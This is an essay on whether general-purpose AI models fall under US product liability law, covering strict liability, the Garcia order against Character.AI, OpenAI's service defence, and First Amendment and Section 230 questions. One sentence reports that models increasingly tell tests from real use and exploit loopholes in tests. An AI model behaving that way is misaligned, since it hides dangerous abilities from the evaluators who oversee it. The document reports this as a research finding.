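# Is AI just software? Product liability and general-purpose AI models

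## What "AI is just software" claims, and what product liability requires

Product liability is the law under which makers and sellers pay for harm caused by their defective products. In the United States, judges developed most of it state by state, and it took its modern form in the early 1960s in lawsuits over a car and a power tool. General-purpose AI models reached the public about sixty years later. They are trained on broad data and can do many tasks, most of which nobody specified in advance. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on one. Companies also adapt these models to particular fields, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science prepared for governments.

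Injured users and their families have begun to sue the companies that train these models (the developers), many under product liability. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. Companies, senators and investors respond to suits like these, or to the worries behind them, with some version of "AI is just software". They mean quite different things by it, and explaining the differences requires a little law.

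### Negligence, strict liability and defects

The default rule for accidental injury is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Someone burned by a kettle who sues the maker for negligence has to prove what a careful maker would have done and that this one did less. Most of the evidence is in the maker's factory. Before 1960, the main alternative was to sue on a warranty, which is a seller's promise that the goods are sound. As a rule, only the parties to a sale could enforce a warranty, so a driver who bought a car from a dealer usually couldn't enforce one against the manufacturer.

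Two decisions ended this, according to a later court opinion on Justia. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court held both the manufacturer and the retailer of a defective car liable without requiring a contract. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court dropped the language of warranty and treated the manufacturer's liability as a matter of tort, the law of civil wrongs. The result was strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant was careless.

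The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, set out the rule in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. *Strict Liability Defined* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) has the full text. Section 402A covers anyone in the business of selling a product who sells it "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The product must reach the user without substantial change and cause physical harm to the user or the user's property. When these conditions are met, the seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", and even if the injured person bought nothing from that seller. The rule applies to wholesalers and retailers as well as manufacturers, but not to someone who sells an old car to a neighbour, because that person is not in the business of selling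 cars.

The Institute's Third Restatement, of 1998, replaced section 402A, although many courts still work from the older text. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the maker's intended design, such as a loose wire in a single kettle.
- A design defect is a danger in the intended design itself, which every kettle of that type therefore shares.
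- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Liability is strict in the full sense only for manufacturing defects. The maker of a kettle with a loose wire is liable however good its inspections were. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must pass a risk-utility test by showing that a safer alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost. This is close to showing that the maker was unreasonable.

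Under strict liability, a claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker of a sharp kitchen knife, for example, is not liable for every cut finger. In September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, posted a proposal to make AI companies "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the post with full agreement, but no existing product rule goes so far. Most of the trouble with AI models begins with the need to prove defect and causation.

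In its commentary on section 402A, the Institute justifies making even a careful company pay on the ground that, by selling goods to the public, the company takes on a special responsibility toward the people who rely on them. The scholars whose work led to the rule, chiefly Fleming James, Friedrich Kessler and William Prosser, made a more economic argument, known as enterprise liability. As the legal scholar Robert Pushaw summarises it, making a business pay for the injuries its products cause forces it to count them among its costs, spreads the loss fairly, and makes the public safer. If injuries add a few cents to the price of a kettle, every buyer bears a small part of a loss that would otherwise ruin one household. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, used the safety argument when he and Hawley introduced an AI liability bill in 2025. In a Senate Judiciary Committee statement,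 *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, he said that letting victims sue would force companies to develop their products "with safety in mind".

None of these reasons depends on the product being a solid object. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can spread a loss at least as well as a kettle maker can, and its users are even less able to inspect what they are getting. The argument about building the cost of accidents into the price fits AI less well, because a company or its insurer has to estimate how many accidents there will be, and that is hard for something people use to plan holidays, write contracts and ask about their medicines.

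### Three claims in the same words

Companies defending these lawsuits call their AI "software" to avoid product liability altogether. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of those characters. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that "product liability law does not apply to a service like Character.AI" (quoted in Calvert 2025, *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*). OpenAI makes the same argument in the California cases, where its filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". This argument, which we call the service claim, is that AI is software, software is a service, and product liability covers only products.

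The service claim has a respectable history. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that for decades American courts dealt with faulty programs mainly under contract law and the user agreements that came with them. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual grounds: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures look more like bad service than like a broken part. But the consequences for an injured user are severe, because software companies offer their programs "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that nobody can negotiate. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that courts rejected such disclaimers for physical goods long ago but still allow them for software. Negligence is a weak fallback, because lawyers have struggled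 to define a programmer's standard of care. The service claim is now in dispute, since in May 2025 the federal court in Florida declined to dismiss Garcia's product claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app (the Garcia order).

Hawley reaches the opposite conclusion about the same technology. When introducing the bill with Durbin, the senator said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). This is the ordinary-product claim. Hawley does not use the word "software" here, and what AI consists of hardly matters to the argument, since a company made it, put it on the market and profits from it. European legislators took this view of software in the European Union's revised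 Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853 (the Directive). The toy car analogy favors Hawley's argument, though, because a toy car has one purpose and a parent can show which part broke.

The remaining claim, the authorship claim, is about facts rather than legal categories. It is that people write what an AI system does, so every failure traces back to a human choice. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes at length. Andreessen was responding to the fear that AI might decide to kill everyone, not discussing liability, but the same idea appears in court. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in Texas, died after combining the herbal supplement kratom, the sedative Xanax and alcohol. Nelson's parents sued in 2026, blaming "the medical advice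 ChatGPT was programmed to provide", as Moneywise reports. The word "programmed" suggests that somebody at OpenAI wrote the advice, or wrote a rule that was bound to produce it.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes a more careful position. In a talk covered by DataIQ in *Regulate AI architecture, says professor*, she argued that nobody should ever hold an AI system itself responsible, because people built it and because the company behind it could easily shift blame onto a system with legal responsibility of its own. Her argument can hold even if nobody wrote the behaviour in question. A brewer is responsible for a bad batch of beer although no employee decided what each yeast cell would do. Bryson also said that investigators can look at "the code, any logs, and the reliability". Logs and reliability figures are available for AI models, at least to the company that runs them, but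 looking at the code is much less useful.

A maker can be liable for a defect nobody chose, such as a loose wire in a kettle, so product liability does not depend entirely on the authorship claim. It is also wrong to infer that a company escapes liability because its system "acted on its own". The legal scholar Jerrold Soh, in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, traces that inference to a habit of explaining behaviour by an actor's inner character and neglecting the circumstances that produced it, which for an AI system include the people who made it. Authorship does matter in proving a design defect, because the claimant must identify something the maker did and could have done differently. Whether the claimant can do that depends on how developers make models.

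### How a model differs from a written program

Suppose a programmer writes a dose calculator that multiplies the patient's weight in kilograms by a number of milligrams per kilogram. The programmer types 15 where the medical reference has 1.5, so every patient who uses the calculator for that drug gets ten times the right dose. An expert witness can open the source code, find the faulty line and look up in the project's records who typed it and when. In large programs, some faults come from thousands of lines interacting in ways nobody foresaw, but each step the computer takes still follows from an instruction that someone wrote. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote in an essay covered by Axios in *Jensen Huang* (2026) that traditional software runs on rules written beforehand and AI does not.

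A developer begins a language model with pretraining. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Given a stretch of text, the formula produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process through trillions of tokens. Engineers don't enter any facts about medicines during this process, so if the finished model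 produces correct doses, it is because many texts containing correct doses each shifted the weights a little.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as example answers written by experts or replies scored by human raters or other programs. It adjusts the same weights in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get much of their improvement from work after pretraining. Fine-tuning makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely, but it does not install a rule that the computer must follow.

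The system prompt and filters are two further layers outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a company places before each user's message, usually hidden from the user ("answer only questions about medicines"). A person writes it, as with program code, but the model processes it as more text, which changes the probabilities of the reply without guaranteeing any particular result. Filters are separate checks that block certain questions or answers. Some are ordinary code, such as a table of maximum doses, and a mistake in that table is as traceable as the mistake in the dose calculator. Other filters are themselves trained models.

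The authorship claim is about half right. People choose the training text, the scoring, the system prompt, the filters, the tests and the release date, and a court can examine every one of those choices, but people do not choose the particular answer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay quoted by the National Law Review that an ordinary program does what it does "because a human specifically programmed" it in, whereas when a generative AI system summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" it picks one word over another. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, write that a system that reaches its goals without explicit instructions produces outputs that are less certain than those of ordinary software. Amodei has an interest in the matter because people may sue his company,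 but his description is accurate. It also does not obviously help developers, since being unable to explain a product does not show that the company selling it was careful.

### The dosage example

An invented case helps separate the legal steps. A developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet, keeping the weights on its own servers. A small company pays to fine-tune the model on several thousand questions and answers about medicines. It writes a system prompt, adds a filter that blocks questions about recreational drugs, and sells the result as a pharmacy app. This company is a deployer, meaning a company that builds a model into a service. Its terms of use state that the app does not give medical advice.

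A user with rheumatoid arthritis has a new prescription for methotrexate, which patients with that condition take once a week. Taking the weekly amount every day can poison the bone marrow. The label reads "take as directed". The user asks the app how to take the tablets, and it displays the right number of milligrams but tells the user to take them once daily. After a week of this, the user has mouth sores and a rapidly falling blood count, and spends nine days in hospital. The user recovers but has a large bill and has lost a month's wages.

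Nobody at either company wrote "once daily". When engineers later ask the same app the same question a thousand times, it gives the weekly schedule 996 times and the daily one four times.

Two real lawsuits resemble the dosage example. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT recommended doses and suggested drugs to suit the experience their son wanted, and they are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Responding to a separate suit over medical advice, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and is no substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. OpenAI also invites users to upload their health records. Both suits concern a developer's own chatbot, whereas the dosage example has a second company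 between the developer and the patient, which makes it harder to say who made the thing that failed.

### Six features that strain the comparison

The most obvious difficulty is that the patient's expert witness can't point to a faulty line of code. Even with the model's complete weights, the expert has only billions of numbers, none of which is the methotrexate error. The expert can measure how often the error occurs and perhaps show which kinds of training make it rarer, but that is a different kind of evidence from a dated typing mistake.

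The app's answers also vary. It gave the right schedule 996 times in a thousand, and the same weights produced the other four answers, because the computer normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If 5,000 patients a year ask the question, about twenty of them will read "once daily". The kettle with the loose wire has an identifiable fault that other kettles of the same model lack, whereas every user of the app has the same product and only some get the dangerous answer.

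A general-purpose model also has no fixed purpose to judge it by, whereas a kettle can be judged by how it boils water. The developer in the example did not set out to build a product for answering pharmacy questions, and may never have tested the model on a question about methotrexate. A spreadsheet has no fixed purpose either, but it shows a dose only after somebody has typed in the figures or the formula.

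Some of a model's abilities are discovered only after release. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. Medicines are a partial precedent, since their rarer side effects also emerge once millions of people take them, but a medicine does not act differently because it is being tested.

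The maker's continuing control, by contrast, strengthens the case against the developer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model named in many of the current lawsuits. A toy company cannot remotely repair a toy car it has sold, but makers of ordinary online software have the same power as these developers. Developers that publish their weights for anyone to download give up most of this control because they cannot recall the copies.

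Finally, the output is language. The words "once daily" on a screen can cause harm only if a person reads them, believes them and takes the tablets, so a defendant can dispute causation. In the United States, a defendant can also make a constitutional argument. Character Technologies argued first in its motion, before raising anything about services, that the First Amendment's protection of speech bars courts from imposing liability for what its characters say.

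## Is a model a product, a service or speech?

Before the methotrexate patient can rely on strict liability, a court has to decide whether the pharmacy app, or the model inside it, is a product. Both companies can argue that they provide a service, or that words injured the patient and product liability does not cover words. If those arguments fail, they can invoke the First Amendment, or Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers tend to treat these defences as one, but a company can lose one and win another. A printed book, for example, is a product, and the First Amendment also protects its text.

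### Charts, mushrooms and the definition of a product

Section 402A does not define "product", and its commentary only gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines the term in section 19, which the Garcia order (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025) quotes in a footnote. A product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", meaning movable things that people can touch. Other things, such as land, buildings and electricity, also count when people distribute and use them in a way "sufficiently analogous" to ordinary goods. A separate clause excludes services, even commercial ones. A language model could therefore still be a product even though nobody can touch it. To decide, a judge has to compare how companies distribute it and how people use it with the sale and use of goods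 like kettles.

Courts had trouble classifying information long before AI. Jeppesen publishes the charts that pilots follow when landing by instruments. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated one of these charts as a defective product. The figures on it were correct, but two drawings of the approach appeared to have the same scale when they did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure designed by the government. In both cases, the defect was in the information rather than the paper or ink.

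Six years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a book the same way. Tyler Tone recounts the case in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that objects to many of the current lawsuits. In 1988 two enthusiasts took *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* foraging, ate mushrooms that it identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The judges compared the guide with a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, in which the paper and print may be a product but the ideas and expression are not. They worried that otherwise nobody would dare to write about cutting trees or keeping bees.

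The judges distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide by reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide is like a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested in passing that software might belong with the charts if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce. The suggestion is not binding, because the case involved no software, but it is one of the more useful remarks in the older cases for people suing AI companies.

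The compass comparison is not very satisfying, because the foragers also used the guide as a tool when they matched a mushroom to a description and acted on the result. The difference may be how much judgement a user exercises between reading and acting, which is a matter of degree.

Other decisions are less like the dosage example, because they concerned a story's influence on a troubled young person and not a wrong factual instruction. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a 14-year-old in Kentucky had shot and killed three schoolmates, and the victims' parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, distinguished ideas from their containers, such as cassettes, and held that the ideas were not products. It had earlier rejected a mother's suit over the game Dungeons & Dragons, and another federal court took the same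 view of the video games that families blamed for the Columbine school shooting. When readers have sued over wrong instructions, publishers have mostly won. Tone lists failed negligence claims over remedies in nursing textbooks, directions in a metalsmithing book and advice from diet promoters.

### From things to functions

Unlike a book, an app has no paper and ink that a judge can separate from its ideas, so some courts have begun to look at what particular parts of an app do. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app was defective and had distracted the driver. Lyft replied that its app was not a product. A Florida trial court disagreed, because the claim arose from how the app worked and not from any idea or expression in it.

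Courts have split over how to classify social media platforms in product liability suits. In March 2023 a California trial court decided in *Jacobs v. Meta* that Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, is more like a service than a product. It left open whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year a federal court in California, handling a large group of suits over adolescents' addiction to social media, considered each alleged defect separately instead of classifying whole platforms. It asked whether each was closer to a tangible thing or to ideas and content. A parental control, for instance, works much like a childproof cap on a medicine bottle. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, calls this approach "function-focused" and treats the Garcia order as its extension to chatbots.

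A judge can separate a social media platform's features from its posts because the company builds the features and other people write the posts. This distinction fits chatbots less naturally, because the company builds the features and its model writes the text.

### The Garcia order

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. According to his mother's complaint, its characters imitated hesitation and typing, and many insisted they were real people when asked. Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, came to believe he was in love with one of them, and withdrew from school sports and from his family. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

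Judge Anne Conway had to assume all of this was true, because Character Technologies had asked her to dismiss the suit. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the claimant would have a case if her allegations were true.

On the product question, Conway considered the purpose of strict liability and the decisions of other states, as the Florida Supreme Court does in new situations. That court had earlier used this approach to hold companies strictly liable for goods they lease. The leasing precedent helps claimants against software companies, which often argue that they license their programs rather than sell them.

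Conway then separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. She held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Setzer, but that they were "only possible" because of the alleged design defects.

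That last step is the weakest in the ruling. The foragers could not have relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* if nobody had sold it, but the Ninth Circuit did not think this made a wrong description a defective product. Conway's reasoning works better for a single feature such as an age check, which might have kept a 14-year-old out of these conversations whatever the characters said.

The company based its First Amendment defence on its users' right to receive speech, not on any right of its own to speak. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had once allowed to argue on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the characters' replies were speech. It compared them to dialogue in video games and posts on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that it had not explained *how* they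 were alike. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was not clear anybody had expressed anything here. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about content moderation. Barrett suggested that an algorithm is expressive when it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message, but might not be when a platform's owners leave that decision to an AI tool.

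Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule out that it was speech, and the company could have raised the point again once there was evidence.

A defendant in a federal court normally has to wait until the end of a case to appeal, but a judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important and debatable point of law. Character Technologies asked for one. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the request and called Judge Conway's approach to speech "unduly narrow and dismissive". In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or to reopen the suit for good cause. Google was a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the technology behind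 the app. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

The best-known American ruling that a chatbot app can be a product is therefore one trial judge's decision on untested allegations. Other judges can cite it but don't have to follow it. The ruling also concerns an app with a sign-up page, an age rating and a menu of characters. The developer in the dosage example sells access to a model that has none of these. Most of the design features on Conway's list belong to the app and would be missing from a claim about the model alone.

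### OpenAI's service argument

In the California cases, OpenAI is making the service argument that Character Technologies lost. If a court agreed, the strict liability claims would fail, but the families could still try to prove negligence, which does not require a product. Conway let Garcia's negligence claims proceed separately. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it predicts that such a ruling would be "dispositive". OpenAI made the argument again in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises the company's position as that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one.

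The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) calls the suits the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". That title is a label for organising the suits, not a finding, so it does not count against the company.

The argument has some merit. A ChatGPT user receives no copy of the model. OpenAI runs the model on computers it controls, can alter it at any time, and generates a new reply to every message. Google made a similar argument in a suit over another user's suicide, saying that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

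Services in tort law are typically things like surgery and legal advice, where a person applies skill to one client's problem. Even a good surgeon can't guarantee the result, so courts ask only whether the surgeon took reasonable care. OpenAI trains a model in advance and uses the same weights for everyone who selects it. This is much closer to mass production, since nobody at the company works on an individual user's question.

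The service argument also produces an odd result for developers that publish their weights. Someone who downloads a model receives a fixed file and runs it at home, much like a program on a disc. If remote access makes ChatGPT a service, then OpenAI, which can correct its model overnight, escapes strict liability more easily than a developer that cannot recall its copies. (The second developer might escape for a different reason, since section 19 requires commercial distribution and some developers give their weights away.)

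Courts have not resolved this. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, it is unclear whether strict liability applies to language models, because courts have typically seen software as a service. The California families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. In one of the newer claims, which resembles the dosage example, a Florida pastor alleges that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

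### The First Amendment objection

A private lawsuit can raise a constitutional question because a court that orders someone to pay damages is using the power of the state. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors.

Tone bases the case against product liability on that decision and on *Winter*. Manufacturers pay for hidden defects because buyers cannot inspect a car's accelerator for themselves, but Tone argues that readers can weigh an idea and reject it. A manufacturer can also foresee what a faulty accelerator will do, while a speaker cannot foresee everything that people will do with words. Liability would have worse side effects for AI models than for newspapers, because a developer cannot check every sentence in advance as an editor can.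 Developers would respond by blocking whole subjects, beginning with the practical questions that users find most valuable.

The point about readers is unconvincing in the case of the methotrexate patient, who asked the app because the label was unclear and had no more chance of spotting the error than a driver has of spotting a faulty accelerator. Developers can also foresee errors in a way that authors cannot, by putting one question to a model a thousand times and counting the wrong answers. The worry about closing off subjects is more serious. An app that refused every question about medicines would never give a wrong dose, but many users would be worse off, including some who now catch a pharmacist's mistake by asking.

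Tone also compares a chatbot to a stranger who gives advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found no liability when a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court presumed that an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself. The comparison helps little in Garcia's case, because her son was a child. It also fits the pharmacy app poorly, because a company that sells answers about medicines invites customers to rely on it, which a stranger does not.

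In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in internet law, attacks the Garcia order more directly. He thinks that intangible things should never be products and that Judge Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that Character AI's output is speech. In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and a court can reasonably question only who the speaker is. He also complains that Conway ignored *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because an "addictive" game may simply be an engaging one.

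Goldman's argument is stronger on speech than on products. Section 19 allows electricity to count as a product, so American law does not limit products to physical objects. But the First Amendment probably has some bearing on a machine that people use to read and write. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that without any First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief in Garcia's case arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. Neowin's *The EFF's latest legal battle reveals a grim free speech fight* explains that the creators' choices include those made in reinforcement learning, the stage of fine-tuning in which developers reward some replies over others.

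Goldman objects to Conway's line between design and content, arguing that designing an app is itself expression and that the distinction is "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Goldman also argues that the government cannot force a company to fix some of the supposed defects, because the First Amendment "categorically" forbids a requirement to check ages online. In June 2025, five weeks after the Garcia order, the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages. The decision concerned sexual material and not chatbots in general, but it means that the First Amendment does not forbid all online age checks.

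Some replies to these objections are about timing. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, urged Conway not to dismiss the case before anyone had examined the facts. So did the youth groups in Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A judge cannot tell from the complaint how much a developer's choices shape a given output, because that is partly a technical question.

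Another reply is that the content is protected but the claim is about design. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a court that gave this answer to Meta, which had relied on *Moody*, a case that protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. The court considered it a "very different question" whether the First Amendment prevents liability for harm from design features. For a chatbot, the strength of this reply depends on how clearly design can be distinguished from content.

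In our view, the best reply is that protected speech can still lead to liability. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights but still pay damages for defamation when the claimant proves the level of fault that *Sullivan* and later cases require. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google over false accusations that its chatbot allegedly produced. She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling was not about products, but it suggests a compromise in which a court treats the output as speech but requires some proof of fault before awarding damages. Requiring fault would remove much of the point of strict liability, though less than it seems, because the risk-utility test for design defects is already close to a test of fault.

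### Section 230 and text that nobody posted

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It forbids courts to treat an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Brown (2026) explains in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that if one person defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue whoever wrote the post but not Meta. This protection applies only when someone other than the service provider supplied the information, and it is hard to name such a person when a chatbot composes a sentence.

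Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law clearly gives a company no immunity for content it helped create. When ChatGPT creates something unlawful, he says, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Reason quotes Cox but notes that although Google trained its chatbot and set limits on it, the company cannot predict every reply, so the chatbot might itself be the other content provider. A victim would then have nobody to sue, since a chatbot has no money and no legal personality. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes the same objection to immunity for defamatory output, since on social media the victim can at least sue the person who wrote the post.

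AI companies have a better argument that other people wrote the training data, which a model could be said to "remix". Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it, and cites Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. In the dosage example, thousands of web pages contain the words "once daily", but they refer to other drugs or conditions. The error was applying those words to this patient's question. The companies would have a stronger defence if the app had searched the web and quoted a page with the wrong schedule, because somebody else would then have provided the information.

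Courts seem to be moving toward Cox's position, though mostly in early rulings. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges' growing reluctance to apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that many of the first suits over conversational AI rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

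The two federal defences are also hard to combine. A developer claiming immunity has to argue that somebody else provided the text, but to claim First Amendment rights of its own it has to argue that the text reflects its choices, which a claimant can then cite as evidence of design. This may be why Character Technologies relied on its users' rights. Goldman notes that a defendant who does so need not take a position on who is speaking.

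### Can a court separate design from content?

Even some of Conway's own examples of design involve the content of the messages. Character Technologies could add an age check or a reporting button without changing a word of any reply. But the human mannerisms she listed include stutters and sounds like "Uhm", which are part of the text, and a filter for indecent content has to sort messages by what they contain. Design and content overlap even more in a language model, because the developer mainly designs the weights, which only make some sentences more likely than others. The words "once daily", which appear four times in a thousand, are a result of that design.

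The patient's lawyer can therefore describe the same event as a complaint about a sentence ("The app told my client to take methotrexate every day") or about a machine ("The app displays doses without checking them, and gets this schedule wrong four times in a thousand"). It would be unsatisfactory if the result depended on the lawyer's wording, and a court refused to let it in a case about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. A family whose daughter had taken her own life blamed Netflix's recommendation algorithm, but the court replied, in a passage that Tone quotes, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

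That test is simple, but it excludes too many claims. It would rule out the methotrexate claim, and also the claims over Jeppesen's charts, since the pilots came to harm by following information. It would also rule out a claim over the dose calculator in which a programmer typed 15 for 1.5, because the calculator injures people by showing them a figure that they read and believe. Yet it would be odd to defend that figure as the programmer's protected opinion.

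A court could instead ask whether the company can remove the danger without restricting the ideas users receive. An age check for a companion app would usually pass this test, as would a table in the pharmacy app that holds back a daily schedule for methotrexate when the user has rheumatoid arthritis. Users could still read about the drug, its history, or why some doctors dislike it. A rule that no character may ever discuss death would fail because it would stop a great deal of ordinary fiction. But even if a court identifies a narrow remedy, a company worried about the next lawsuit may choose a broad one and block medical questions altogether.

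The chart cases suggest looking at how people use the text. The patient wanted a schedule to follow rather than an opinion. There was also no author with a view about methotrexate whom liability might silence, since the same app gave the weekly schedule 996 times. In *Winter*, by contrast, somebody had written the descriptions and meant them. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Volokh doubts a related argument, that emotional manipulation sets chatbot cases apart. He seems right about manipulation, which novels and songs also attempt, but a wrong dose can cause harm without affecting the reader's emotions.

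Tone proposes instead to distinguish what an AI system says from what it does. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, ordinary tort law can apply, because the claim targets an action. Suppose the pharmacy app sends its schedule to an automatic pill dispenser instead of a screen. The model produces the same two words, and the patient swallows the same tablets. On Tone's approach, probably only the patient with the dispenser could sue. The only difference is that the patient reading the screen had a chance to doubt the answer. That difference justifies examining the patient's own conduct when deciding causation, but it is a poor reason to hold that the app is not a product.

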